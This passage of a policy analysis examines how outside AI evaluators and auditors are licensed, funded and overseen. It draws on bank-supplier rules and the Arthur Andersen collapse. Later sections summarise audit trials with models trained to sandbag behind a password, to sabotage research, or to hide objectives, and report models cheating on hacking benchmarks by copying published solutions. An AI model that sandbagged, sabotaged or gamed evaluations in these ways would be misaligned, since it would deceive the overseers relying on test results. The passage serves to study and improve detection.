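The department would have to revoke a licence if the organisation lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The last ground would not apply if the organisation had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. If several developers shared the organisation, they would all lose their assessor on the same day. The bill gives them no grace period, though the department might add one in its regulations.

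The timetable could also create dependence on one organisation. Very large developers would have one year to hire a licensed organisation, starting when the department first licensed one that could take on a client. A single licence could therefore start the one-year period for all of these developers, even if the licensed organisation had only enough staff to serve one or two of them.

Other parts of the bill would reduce the risk of shared errors. The list of subcontractors would let the department see when several licensed organisations relied on the same specialist. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. The bill does not require a different organisation to do this, but a second assessor would be more likely to catch the first one's mistakes.

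Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed organisations, their capacity and the barriers to entering the market. Of these rules, this one comes closest to addressing concentration. But the office could not make the department act on its findings, and the bill asks it to recommend ways to protect evaluators' independence, not ways to increase their number.

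The bill would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without such protection, a small newcomer might be unable to insure itself against a billion-dollar claim. But an evaluator that can't be sued for negligence has less financial reason to be careful, and carelessness at a shared evaluator affects several developers. DORA, by contrast, requires banks' testers to carry insurance that covers negligence.

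The bill's incident rule is broader than the one in Illinois because it counts losing control of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Developers would arguably have had to report the 2026 break-ins within 72 hours of discovering them. That duty would not have applied to Irregular, the only company that could have connected all four cases.

OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee early that month. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

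If the federal bill does pass, developers may not need separate audits for Illinois, because the state can accept compliance with a federal law whose audit and reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as its own. That would save scarce staff, but both governments would then rely on the same audit, including any mistakes in it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers model testing, which the Illinois act largely leaves to developers. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Charnock and colleagues note, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience testing models and good information security.

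The Code lets a developer go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model already judged acceptable. The second is when the developer started looking early and still could not find anyone qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

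The second exception is reasonable when a single developer can't find an evaluator. But if a shared evaluator closed, all its clients would be looking for a replacement at the same time, and each client that failed to find one could rely on the exception. Several models might then reach the market without an outside check, just when their developers had lost the evaluator that knew the models best.

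When testers are scarce, a European bank can hire a less qualified one and still get an outside test, but a developer that uses the Code's exception gets no outside test.

### Voluntary standards and accreditation

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The conditions cover the evaluator's independence, its access to the developer's systems and how openly it can report. Charnock and colleagues say the forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined conditions that would make them credible.

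Evaluators could be easier to replace if developers offered them all the same basic access and publication rights, because a new evaluator would have less to negotiate when another withdrew. Anthropic's conditions for outside testers standardize some terms on containment, but they apply only to tests of Anthropic's models. AEF-1 could apply to any developer, but it is voluntary, and it can't provide a second biology tester where there is only one.

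Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme closer to the system for financial auditors, with several levels of certification and separate endorsements for specialities. The endorsements would help measure dependence because they would show, for example, if only one of 20 accredited auditors could assess biological risks.

They also propose an official "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of publicly traded companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that wrote standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Because it would oversee every auditor, it could notice one that was cutting corners for several clients, or a flawed method that many auditors used.

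The paper warns against single points of failure, and the new body could become one. If it approved a bad standard, every auditor might follow it. Government approval offers some protection if officials have enough expertise to question what the body sends them.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all benefit from greater demand for audits. But accreditation would also subject those organisations to outside scrutiny, and they could lose their accredited status, so the proposals are not purely in their interest.

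### Too few clients for independence

To keep auditors independent of the companies they audit, Brundage and colleagues call for public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying for audits. Another possible safeguard is to cap the share of an auditor's revenue from any one client.

The difficulty is that a cap requires a minimum number of clients. If all of them pay the same, the minimum is 1 divided by the cap, rounded up:

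15 per cent cap: 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7, so at least 7 clients

10 per cent cap: 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 clients

With five to ten covered developers, an auditor might need most or all of them as clients. The table shows the largest number of auditors that could comply with each cap if all audits cost the same and auditors had no other income.

| Developers | Auditors hired by each | Most auditors under a 15% cap | Most auditors under a 10% cap |
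|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 15 per cent cap is meant to make auditors independent, but in this market it would make developers share them. If eight developers each hired one auditor and paid equal fees, they would all have to use the same one to comply with the cap. All eight would then depend on an auditor that depended little on any one of them. Unequal fees would make compliance harder, because one large client can put an auditor over the limit even if it has many small ones.

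Auditors can avoid this problem by earning money elsewhere. Under a 15 per cent cap, an auditor with four developers as clients could get at most 60 per cent of its revenue from them and would need the other 40 per cent from other work or donations. To charge one developer $2 million, it would need total revenue of at least $13.3 million. Accenture could easily meet that condition, and METR avoids it by refusing developers' money, but a new specialist firm whose first client was OpenAI would exceed the cap from the start.

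A regulator could phase in the cap to give new firms a few years to find more clients. Alternatively, the common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press could choose and pay the auditors, so that no developer could threaten to take its fees elsewhere. A small auditor could then work for one or two developers without depending on their goodwill for its income. It would still depend on them for timely access, and a revenue cap would not change that either.

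### New entrants or the same few?

Mandatory audits should attract new firms, because an annual legal requirement is a steadier source of work than audits developers choose to commission. Illinois left almost 18 months between signing the act and starting the audits, which is enough time to hire and train a team. The act's competence rule lets accountants, consultants and security companies enter the market by working with specialists. The act also gives auditors a right to the documents they need, so a new firm with a contract doesn't have to negotiate for each document.

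But developers still choose their evaluators. A developer that has already vetted an evaluator's staff and security has good reason to hire it again. A newcomer would compete for perhaps ten contracts a year and might spend heavily on security without winning any. Federal licensing would add to the cost, and its independence test could exclude some obvious candidates. Accenture sells AI services, and Goodfire helps OpenAI's researchers monitor training, so both might struggle to show they are independent of the AI industry.

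One conflict of interest could help newcomers. If METR tested a developer's model and then audited the developer's safety practices, it might have to judge how well the developer had used METR's results. The Illinois act requires auditors to disclose conflicts but does not forbid this one. If developers avoided it anyway, they would need different organisations for testing and auditing, which would leave audit work for firms that do no testing.

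New entrants are therefore more likely in auditing than in specialist testing. A consulting firm can learn to check whether a company followed its own procedures, and the law now gives it a reason to. It can't easily build a realistic hacking test or judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Neither the Illinois act nor the federal bill sets a minimum number of such tests. The new auditors would probably go to Irregular, SecureBio or METR for that expertise. The number of licensed organisations could then rise each year while most of them relied on the same few subcontractors.

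## Would official designation suit AI evaluators?

If the new auditors rely on a few specialists such as Irregular and METR, governments may want to oversee those specialists directly, as Britain and the EU now oversee Amazon's cloud business. Irregular would probably meet the banking criteria for designation, and METR might. But a regulator wouldn't need to designate anyone to impose the duties that would have helped most in 2026, and some of the other duties could leave developers with even fewer evaluators.

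### Two evaluators and the banking tests

The British and EU regimes both take into account a supplier's clients, how important its work is to them, how easily they could replace it and how much harm its failure would cause. Irregular ran hacking tests for four developers. METR is a non-profit with embedded roles at two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

A threshold based on client numbers would exclude few AI evaluators. DORA's screen rules out most suppliers by requiring them to serve at least 10 per cent of the firms in some category. Illinois will probably cover five to ten AI developers, so Irregular's four clients would be 40 to 80 per cent of the category and METR's two would be 20 to 40 per cent. Even an evaluator with one client would meet the threshold, so a regulator would have to rely on judgement, as the British Treasury does.

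The importance of an evaluator's work is hard to establish under DORA, which is concerned with damage to the client. If Irregular closed tomorrow, ChatGPT and Claude would keep working, and their developers' own policies would let them release new models without an outside hacking test. Most of the harm from bad testing would fall on others, such as the owners of systems that a misjudged model helps someone attack. Designation criteria for evaluators would therefore have to count harm to the public.

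Irregular is hard to replace. Its co-founder Dan Lahav said in Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI* that some security problems need expertise that AI companies lack. He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI and Anthropic did stay with Irregular after the break-ins. AISI, the main alternative for hacking tests, may share some of Irregular's weaknesses. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Irregular, says in *Partnering with Irregular* that the UK government and Anthropic use Irregular's SOLVE framework for cyber evaluations. A developer that left Irregular over a flaw in SOLVE might find the same flaw at AISI.

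The effects of failure also differ. Irregular's faulty environment harmed companies that had nothing to do with the tests. METR mostly analyses evidence and attacks developers' own monitoring systems, so its mistakes are less likely to harm third parties directly. The greater danger is that people will trust a mistaken judgement by METR, because few other outsiders have seen the evidence behind it.

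| Test | Irregular | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Four developers | Embedded roles at two |
| Importance of the work | Helps decide how strong a model's cyber safeguards should be | Gives an outside view of risks inside the developer |
| Replacement | Difficult, especially when AISI is unavailable | Apollo Research or Accenture could do part of the work |
| Effect of failure | Direct harm to outsiders, or a dangerous model released with weak safeguards | Misplaced confidence, or a leak of rivals' secrets |
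| Likely result | Passes | Borderline |

### Failures that nobody notices

A cloud failure stops a service immediately and visibly. When Amazon's systems failed in October 2025, reports of problems peaked within two hours. But after a poor evaluation, the developer still receives results and the release can go ahead. The developer may be unable to tell that the results are wrong, since it commissioned the test to find out something it didn't know.

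The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that models had tried to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* gives a subtler example from CAISI, the American government's testing institute. CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a benchmark built from old hacking competitions whose solutions are often online, and found models searching for those solutions and copying the answers. Evaluators looking only at the scores would have counted these as successful hacks.

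That kind of cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and a developer has good reason to investigate a result that could delay its release. It has less reason to question good news. Suppose evaluators make 20 serious mistakes, ten that exaggerate a model's danger and ten that understate it. Developers recheck 80 per cent of the alarming results and 20 per cent of the reassuring ones, and every recheck finds the mistake:

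Exaggerations that survive: 10 × 0.2 = 2

Understatements that survive: 10 × 0.8 = 8

Four-fifths of the remaining mistakes would then make models look safer than they are, even though the evaluators had no bias.

Recovery limits and incident exercises would do little about such mistakes, because the mistakes don't interrupt the service. The useful duties are those that require someone to recheck finished work. Rules could require evaluators to keep transcripts and test settings so that another organisation could check a sample. An evaluator that found a flaw would have to tell every client whose results the flaw affected, and those clients would have to correct their system cards.

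Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the assumptions their findings depend on, and that a finding should lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a model's score on a hacking test might be valid only if the model had no access to published solutions. If transcripts later showed that it had, nobody could keep citing the score.

### Which duties would fit

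A register of who tests whom would be cheap and useful. Developers would list their evaluators, the models and risks each one tests, and any subcontractors. The market is so small that a basic version might fit on one page. The register should also cover shared tools, because a list of company names would not show that AISI and Irregular use the same framework.

Evaluators should also have to promptly notify all affected clients and an authority of a shared fault. Britain's rules for critical third parties require this but set no limit in hours for the first report. A fixed limit, such as three days, would be easier to enforce. Evaluators should also have to notify victims. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) points out that Irregular had no disclosure obligations to anyone it damaged, although the company says it made sure the affected parties were informed.

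Irregular has itself called for clearer ways to share information between organisations, and for everyone to agree, before an incident, on rules for sharing transcripts. OpenAI published a voluntary reporting framework in September. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, welcomed such efforts but said it is not enough for them to depend on companies' goodwill (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

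Security rules suit evaluators well if they depend on the work being done rather than the evaluator's importance. An evaluator that tests hacking can attack a stranger's website just as easily whether it has one client or four. Anyone who tests a model with reduced safeguards should therefore have to verify the test environment first, as Anthropic now asks its own testers to do. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told The Next Web that isolation was among the "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, thought that testers probably needed new best practices. The rules could require the basic check and leave the rest to guidance that changes more often.

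Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort, and it would help people judge results they can't check themselves. METR takes no money from AI companies, but The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Curi also reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. None of this shows that the findings were biased, but readers should be able to find it in the investigators' report.

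A strict ban on personal ties would rule out far more qualified evaluators than a disclosure requirement would. The field is small, and many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that build them or know people who work there.

Financial resilience rules would suit AI evaluators least. A firm with annual costs of $12 million would need $6 million for a six-month reserve, and a new firm would have to raise its reserve before it had any clients. Evaluators could more easily meet a duty to warn clients and an authority when they had less than six months' money left. This duty would not keep a failing evaluator open, but it would give clients time to look for another.

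### What the same rules cost a small firm

Suppose complying with a full designation regime costs $2 million a year. This might pay for compliance staff, lawyers, an annual self-assessment, maps of each service and regular scenario tests. The revenues in the table are also assumptions, set at $300,000 per employee for the two evaluators. Irregular (2025) has said only that it earns "millions in annual revenue".

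| Company | Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud giant | $100 billion | 0.002 per cent |
| Evaluator with 50 staff | $15 million | 13 per cent |
| New evaluator with 10 staff | $3 million | 67 per cent |

If the 50-person evaluator normally made a 20 per cent profit, the rules would take two-thirds of it. A firm that could afford to spend only 5 per cent of its revenue on compliance would need:

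$2 million ÷ 0.05 = $40 million in revenue

At $300,000 per employee, that means about 133 staff, almost four times as many as Irregular has. Accenture could absorb the cost without difficulty.

A fixed cost also encourages developers to share evaluators. An evaluator with four clients could recover the $2 million by charging each $500,000 more, whereas a newcomer with one client would have to charge that client the full amount. The rules would make existing evaluators cheaper to hire than new competitors.

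A small evaluator would probably pay less to comply than a cloud company, because it has fewer services to map and test. Regulators could also reduce the requirements. If compliance cost $200,000 a year, the 50-person firm would spend 1.3 per cent of its revenue on it, but the ten-person firm would still spend almost 7 per cent.

Developers could pay instead. If eight developers shared the full cost for five evaluators, each would pay:

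5 × $2 million ÷ 8 = $1.25 million

That is 0.025 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $5 billion. The money could go through a common fund. Anthropic has proposed funding evaluators with either government money or pooled contributions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

### Objections to official status

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organisations" with expertise in AI risk (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers,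 according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

One objection is that official status would entrench existing evaluators. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, warned that designating evaluators now could favour particular methods before anyone knows which are best. Newcomers might have to copy those methods to qualify. Regulators could accept several methods and review them often, but the cost example suggests that entrenchment would still be a serious risk.

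The same letter objects that SB 813 sets too few minimum qualifications and does not require experience with AI assessments. But an experience requirement would favour the existing evaluators even more.

Official status could also give false comfort. The Business Software Alliance argues that a state designation can make an organisation seem credible to customers, courts and the public, whatever its expertise. British rules forbid a designated supplier to imply that regulators endorse it, and a similar ban would help for evaluators. The problem is worse for them because their product is reassurance. People might well assume that a model is safe because an officially approved evaluator has tested it, whereas they are unlikely to assume that a bank's loans are sound because the Treasury has designated its cloud supplier.

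According to CalMatters, an early version of SB 813 would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model, unless someone proved otherwise. Legislators dropped the presumption, and in the late-August version an audit was only relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

Governments might also use their power over evaluators to influence evaluation results. Curi reports that some White House officials consider existing evaluators too close to the AI companies, and that people have criticised METR staff over ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. An administration with such views could refuse to approve a critical evaluator, or threaten to withdraw approval.

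Vague rules would make it easier for a regulator to put pressure on evaluators. GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces late-August text that lets the state consider suspending an organisation for conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity, objectivity or competence. Written reasons and a right of appeal would offer some protection. A regulator also has less leverage if its approval only adds duties and evaluators can work without it.

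It is not obvious who the supervisor should be. CAISI and AISI have technical staff, but both test models themselves, so they would be overseeing organisations that do the same work. AISI also helps fund METR. A July 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-person commission to set the criteria for choosing verification organisations. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have all the necessary expertise. In August, legislators removed the commission and gave the job to the state's Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups.

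The lack of expertise matters less for simple duties. An official doesn't need to understand a hacking test to keep a register or to ask whether Irregular has told all its clients about a fault. Judging whether the test was any good is much harder, and a supervisor without expertise might approve bad work.

Evaluators also work across borders. Irregular is based in Tel Aviv and tests American models, and a foreign regulator could hardly inspect AISI, which belongs to the British government. Within the United States, the trade group TechNet warned California's legislators that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing different frameworks. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by regulating developers instead. If a developer could use only evaluators that accepted certain terms, Irregular would have to accept those terms wherever its offices were. Regulators could also recognise one another's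 approvals, as EU authorities do for test attacks on banks.

A more basic criticism is that evaluations mainly serve the developers. Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk argue that non-profits and governments test models for free, while the companies look responsible and can ignore the results. They also argue that critics end up having to prove a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove it is safe. If they are right, official designation would give more authority to a process that cannot stop a release.

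The criticism is fair about evaluators' limited power, but it undervalues their findings. METR's staff found weaknesses in how both Anthropic and OpenAI monitored their internal AI agents. Legislators could also build on the work of existing evaluators if they decide to make testing compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that third parties test the most powerful models and that the government block the release of any that are too dangerous. Without such a rule, a developer should at least have to explain publicly why it is releasing a model despite an evaluator's warning.

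### Three possible designs

A government could designate a few important evaluators, accredit every evaluator that meets a standard, or place all the duties on developers. Most published proposals combine accreditation with duties on developers. Few detailed proposals call for designation in the British sense, though The Next Web comes close by arguing that governments should regulate evaluation vendors' security.

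| | Designate a few | Accredit all | Duties only on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Evaluators whose failure would do the most harm | Every evaluator doing a certain kind of work | Companies that build the models |
| Effect on new evaluators | Little at first, but costs rise if they become important | They must qualify before they start | No direct cost, but developers choose whom to hire |
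| Finding a shared fault | Easier at designated evaluators | Easier if all must report | Hard unless an authority compares developers' reports |
| Proposals | Closest: The Next Web | McNerney; Bauer-Kahan; Obernolte and Trahan; Brundage and colleagues | Didech and Edly-Allen; Business Software Alliance |

What California calls "designation" is closer to accreditation, because any qualified organisation can apply. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813 with the backing of Fathom, an AI policy group, and Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's federal proposals also rely on licences open to any qualified organisation.

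Designation would let a regulator watch a company like Irregular most closely, but dangerous tests also take place elsewhere. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. Irregular was also not involved in an incident with the Kimi model, which the company Frontier Security was testing with AISI's software. Designating only Irregular would have given a regulator no new power over either test.

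Accreditation could cover every outside tester, but only if the law defines the work broadly enough. Xinhua reports that California's laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A test of how well a model can hack probably falls outside that definition, so Irregular might never have to register. A law that covered such tests could require a few security checks and prompt reporting without imposing the full set of banking duties. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of AB 1405 limited registration fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. That would help small firms, but most of a new evaluator's costs would come from meeting the standard rather than paying the fee.

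Duties on developers are the easiest to enforce, because the companies are few, rich and already known to regulators. Such duties also cover tests that developers run themselves. The Illinois audit law, by state legislators Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen, takes this approach. The Business Software Alliance prefers risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which companies can carry out without an outside auditor. Meta would not have learned under either approach that Irregular's fault had also affected Google.

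Developers' contracts could require an evaluator to report a shared fault to every affected client and to an authority. The contracts would have to let the evaluator report even if the developer objected. Otherwise, a rule meant to improve safety would give developers more control over the organisations that judge them. Anthropic's framework includes a similar protection. It would require developers to hire an independent evaluator and would generally let the evaluator publish anything except confidential information.

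Regulators could start with these duties on developers and a few security and reporting rules for anyone who runs dangerous tests. Designation would make more sense if one evaluator later did most of the required work, such as auditing seven of the ten developers covered in Illinois. That evaluator could spread the cost of compliance over many clients, and its failure would leave most of the industry without an auditor.

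## Testing evaluators and planning for the loss of one

Registering or licensing outside evaluators won't solve two problems for the developers that rely on them. A developer can't easily tell whether an evaluator's results are right, and it may have no replacement if the evaluator disappears shortly before a release. Researchers have begun to measure how often auditors of AI models miss problems. The best precedent for the sudden loss of an evaluator is the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

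### Checking the test environment

The evaluator's equipment is the simplest thing to test, starting with whether a supposedly sealed network is sealed. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to carry out escape attempts. Before those attempts, the model should examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses. Ideally, the sandbox sits inside a second one, so that a successful escape leads only to another closed system.

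A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changing its training environments, the reward-based tasks it uses to train its models, for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration. But human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

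A planted fault would test the evaluator's staff as well as its software. A client could have an engineer open one connection in a copy of the evaluator's environment, inside a second sandbox, and see whether the staff notice and stop the run. The evaluator would agree in its contract to occasional unannounced trials. At Irregular, such a trial might also have shown whether the staff considered an open connection a fault.

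### Trials with planted flaws

Researchers have run similar trials on models. They plant a flaw in a model, often mix it with normal models, and ask auditors to find the flaw. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count misses and false alarms, which nobody can do in an ordinary evaluation.

In a 2025 trial by Marks and colleagues, four teams looked for an objective that the researchers had hidden in a model. Three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026). In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent solved the same task in 13 per cent of runs. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42 per cent. Four independent runs would have succeeded about as often (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43), so the extra runs probably repeated many of the same mistakes.

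In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder. A red team at AISI trained five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting behaviors, such as switching languages. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They identified one of the two underperformers, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models.

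The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. Training was still useful, because a single worked example restored the underperforming models' full ability. Some normal models improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator measuring hacking ability may not need that proof, as long as it can see the model's best performance.

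In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's release audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A researcher who normally helps with these audits identified all five models correctly in two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence in individual transcripts got lost among thousands of others. A client that buys a fully automated audit may therefore get much weaker detection than the researcher's result suggests.

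Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Trial | What the auditors looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | A hidden objective in one model | Three of four teams found it |
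| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | The same objective | 13 per cent of single runs; 42 per cent with pooled runs |
| Taylor and colleagues | Two underperformers among five models | One of five models classified correctly; two of five with training |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Three open saboteurs among five models | Five of five classified correctly by a human with an agent |
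| Sheshadri and colleagues | One hidden behaviour in each of 56 models | 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone; 58.0 per cent with the best tool |

These rates depend on the flaw as much as on the auditor. The agent in *AuditBench*, using the best tool, succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour, but the tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations. An evaluator's score therefore means little unless the planted flaws resemble the ones its clients worry about.

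The trials are also small. An auditor that missed 63 per cent of saboteurs would still catch all three in a trial of three about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To show with similar confidence that its miss rate was below 10 per cent, an auditor would have to catch 29 in a row. The AISI auditors had 32 hours per model in their first phase, and at that rate 29 models would take 928 hours, roughly half a working year.

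That is a lot for one small evaluator to do before every release, but several developers could share the cost. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. Such a fund could pay an independent group to keep a stock of flawed and normal models and send them to evaluators unannounced. The group should choose the flaws itself, since a developer could give a vendor it wanted to keep a flaw that was easy to find. The group would also need to replace the models regularly, because evaluators could practise on them if they became known. Anyone can practise on the *AuditBench* models, so a good score on them might only show that the evaluator had seen them.

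### When a second evaluator helps

A developer can also have a second team repeat an evaluation. How much this helps depends on whether the two teams tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the teams always miss together. The probability that both miss is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

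If each team misses one fault in five, so that p = 0.2:

| Correlation (r) | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

If the two teams' misses are independent, adding the second evaluator cuts the risk by four-fifths. The reduction falls to two-fifths at a correlation of 0.5 and to zero at 1, where the developer pays for two evaluations that give the same result. When the correlation is high, it may be better to spend the money on improving the first evaluator. If that halved its miss rate to 0.1, it would reduce the risk more than hiring a second team whenever the correlation was above 0.375.

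Even when teams share nothing, their misses will be somewhat correlated, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose two teams both find the easier half of all faults, and each independently misses 40 per cent of the harder half. Each team still misses 20 per cent overall, but the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08, which gives a correlation of 0.25.

Shared tools, benchmarks, staff and methods further raise the correlation between evaluators' errors. AISI publishes the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, software for running tests of AI agents safely, and two evaluators that built on it could inherit the same flaw. A shared benchmark leaves the same gaps in both evaluations. Staff who move between evaluators, or work for both as contractors, take their assumptions with them. Two teams that only read transcripts could both fail to notice that a model had learned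 to imitate a weaker one. A developer can cause the same problem by giving both teams the same limited access.

In a trial reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 104 human audits of AI safety experiments fully identified 17 per cent of planted flaws. Combining two audits raised the average score, which gives half credit for partial answers, from 21.9 to 33.9 per cent. Treating those scores as detection rates gives a rough estimate of about 0.3 for the correlation between audits. The best AI auditors found a few flaws that every human had missed, and humans found one that every AI had missed, so pairing different kinds of auditor may work better than using two of the same kind.

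A second evaluator also brings more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models, their errors are independent, and the developer stops a release when either one raises an alarm, it will stop 19 per cent of safe releases. The developer should decide in advance how to settle disagreements, for example by having each evaluator rerun the other's disputed test. Otherwise, it will be tempted to believe whichever evaluator lets it release the model.

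Banks that share a supplier can pool their hacking tests of it. AI developers could also pool their routine hacking tests and spend some of the savings on a second team to test the models that worry them most.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In March 2002, a federal grand jury indicted Arthur Andersen, the fourth-largest accounting firm in the United States, for destroying evidence about Enron. Andersen audited about 2,400 U.S. public companies at the time, according to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). The indictment cast doubt on the audited accounts of those companies, which investors relied on much as the public relies on outside tests of AI models.

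The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, acted within days. *Requirements for Arthur Andersen LLP Auditing Clients* (2002) kept the existing deadlines for financial reports but let clients that had lost their auditor file unaudited figures. These clients had to state prominently on the cover that the figures were unaudited, explain how they would provide audited ones, and generally file those within 60 days. Companies not yet reporting to the SEC, such as those first selling shares to the public, still needed audited accounts from the start.

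A client could also stay with Andersen, but it had to file a letter confirming that Andersen had given assurances about quality control, continuity of the audit staff, and access to experts at the firm's national office. A client that could not get Andersen to reissue an old report could file a copy, clearly marked as a copy.

GAO traced 1,085 clients that changed auditor between October 2001 and the end of 2002. It found that 938, or about 87 per cent, went to one of the four remaining large firms, known as the Big 4, and the other 147 moved to 52 smaller firms. Among clients with more than $5 billion in assets, 85 of 86 chose a Big 4 firm, compared with 71 per cent of those with less than $100 million. Some clients could follow their old audit team to its new employer, which preserved knowledge that would otherwise have been lost with the firm.

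The largest clients moved quickly. By mid-June 2002, Ernst & Young had taken on Hilton, Marriott and Starwood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Company Fading From Big 5 Picture*. Its hotel clients brought in more than 40 per cent of US hospitality industry revenue. Companies wanted an auditor that knew their business, so the collapse made some specialised markets more concentrated than the overall figures suggest.

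After Andersen's collapse, the Big 4 audited more than 78 per cent of US public companies, which accounted for 99 per cent of all public companies' sales. If the large firms had equal market shares, going from five to four would raise the Herfindahl–Hirschman index from 2,000 to 2,500. GAO found no evidence that competition had suffered by 2003, but it doubted that new firms would join the Big 4. Smaller firms lacked staff, expertise, international reach, reputation and capital.

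Congress responded to the accounting scandals with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened auditor independence rules and set up the audit regulator that Brundage and colleagues want to copy for AI. These reforms dealt with bad audits rather than the shortage of auditors, and the independence rules could make the shortage worse. A company often had three or fewer realistic alternatives once it excluded firms with conflicts of interest or too little knowledge of its industry.

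In a 2008 follow-up, GAO expected concentration among auditors of large companies to continue. Most smaller audit firms did not want these clients. Academics and business groups had suggested limiting auditors' liability and creating an office to share technical expertise. The second proposal resembles the idea of sharing test methods among AI evaluators.

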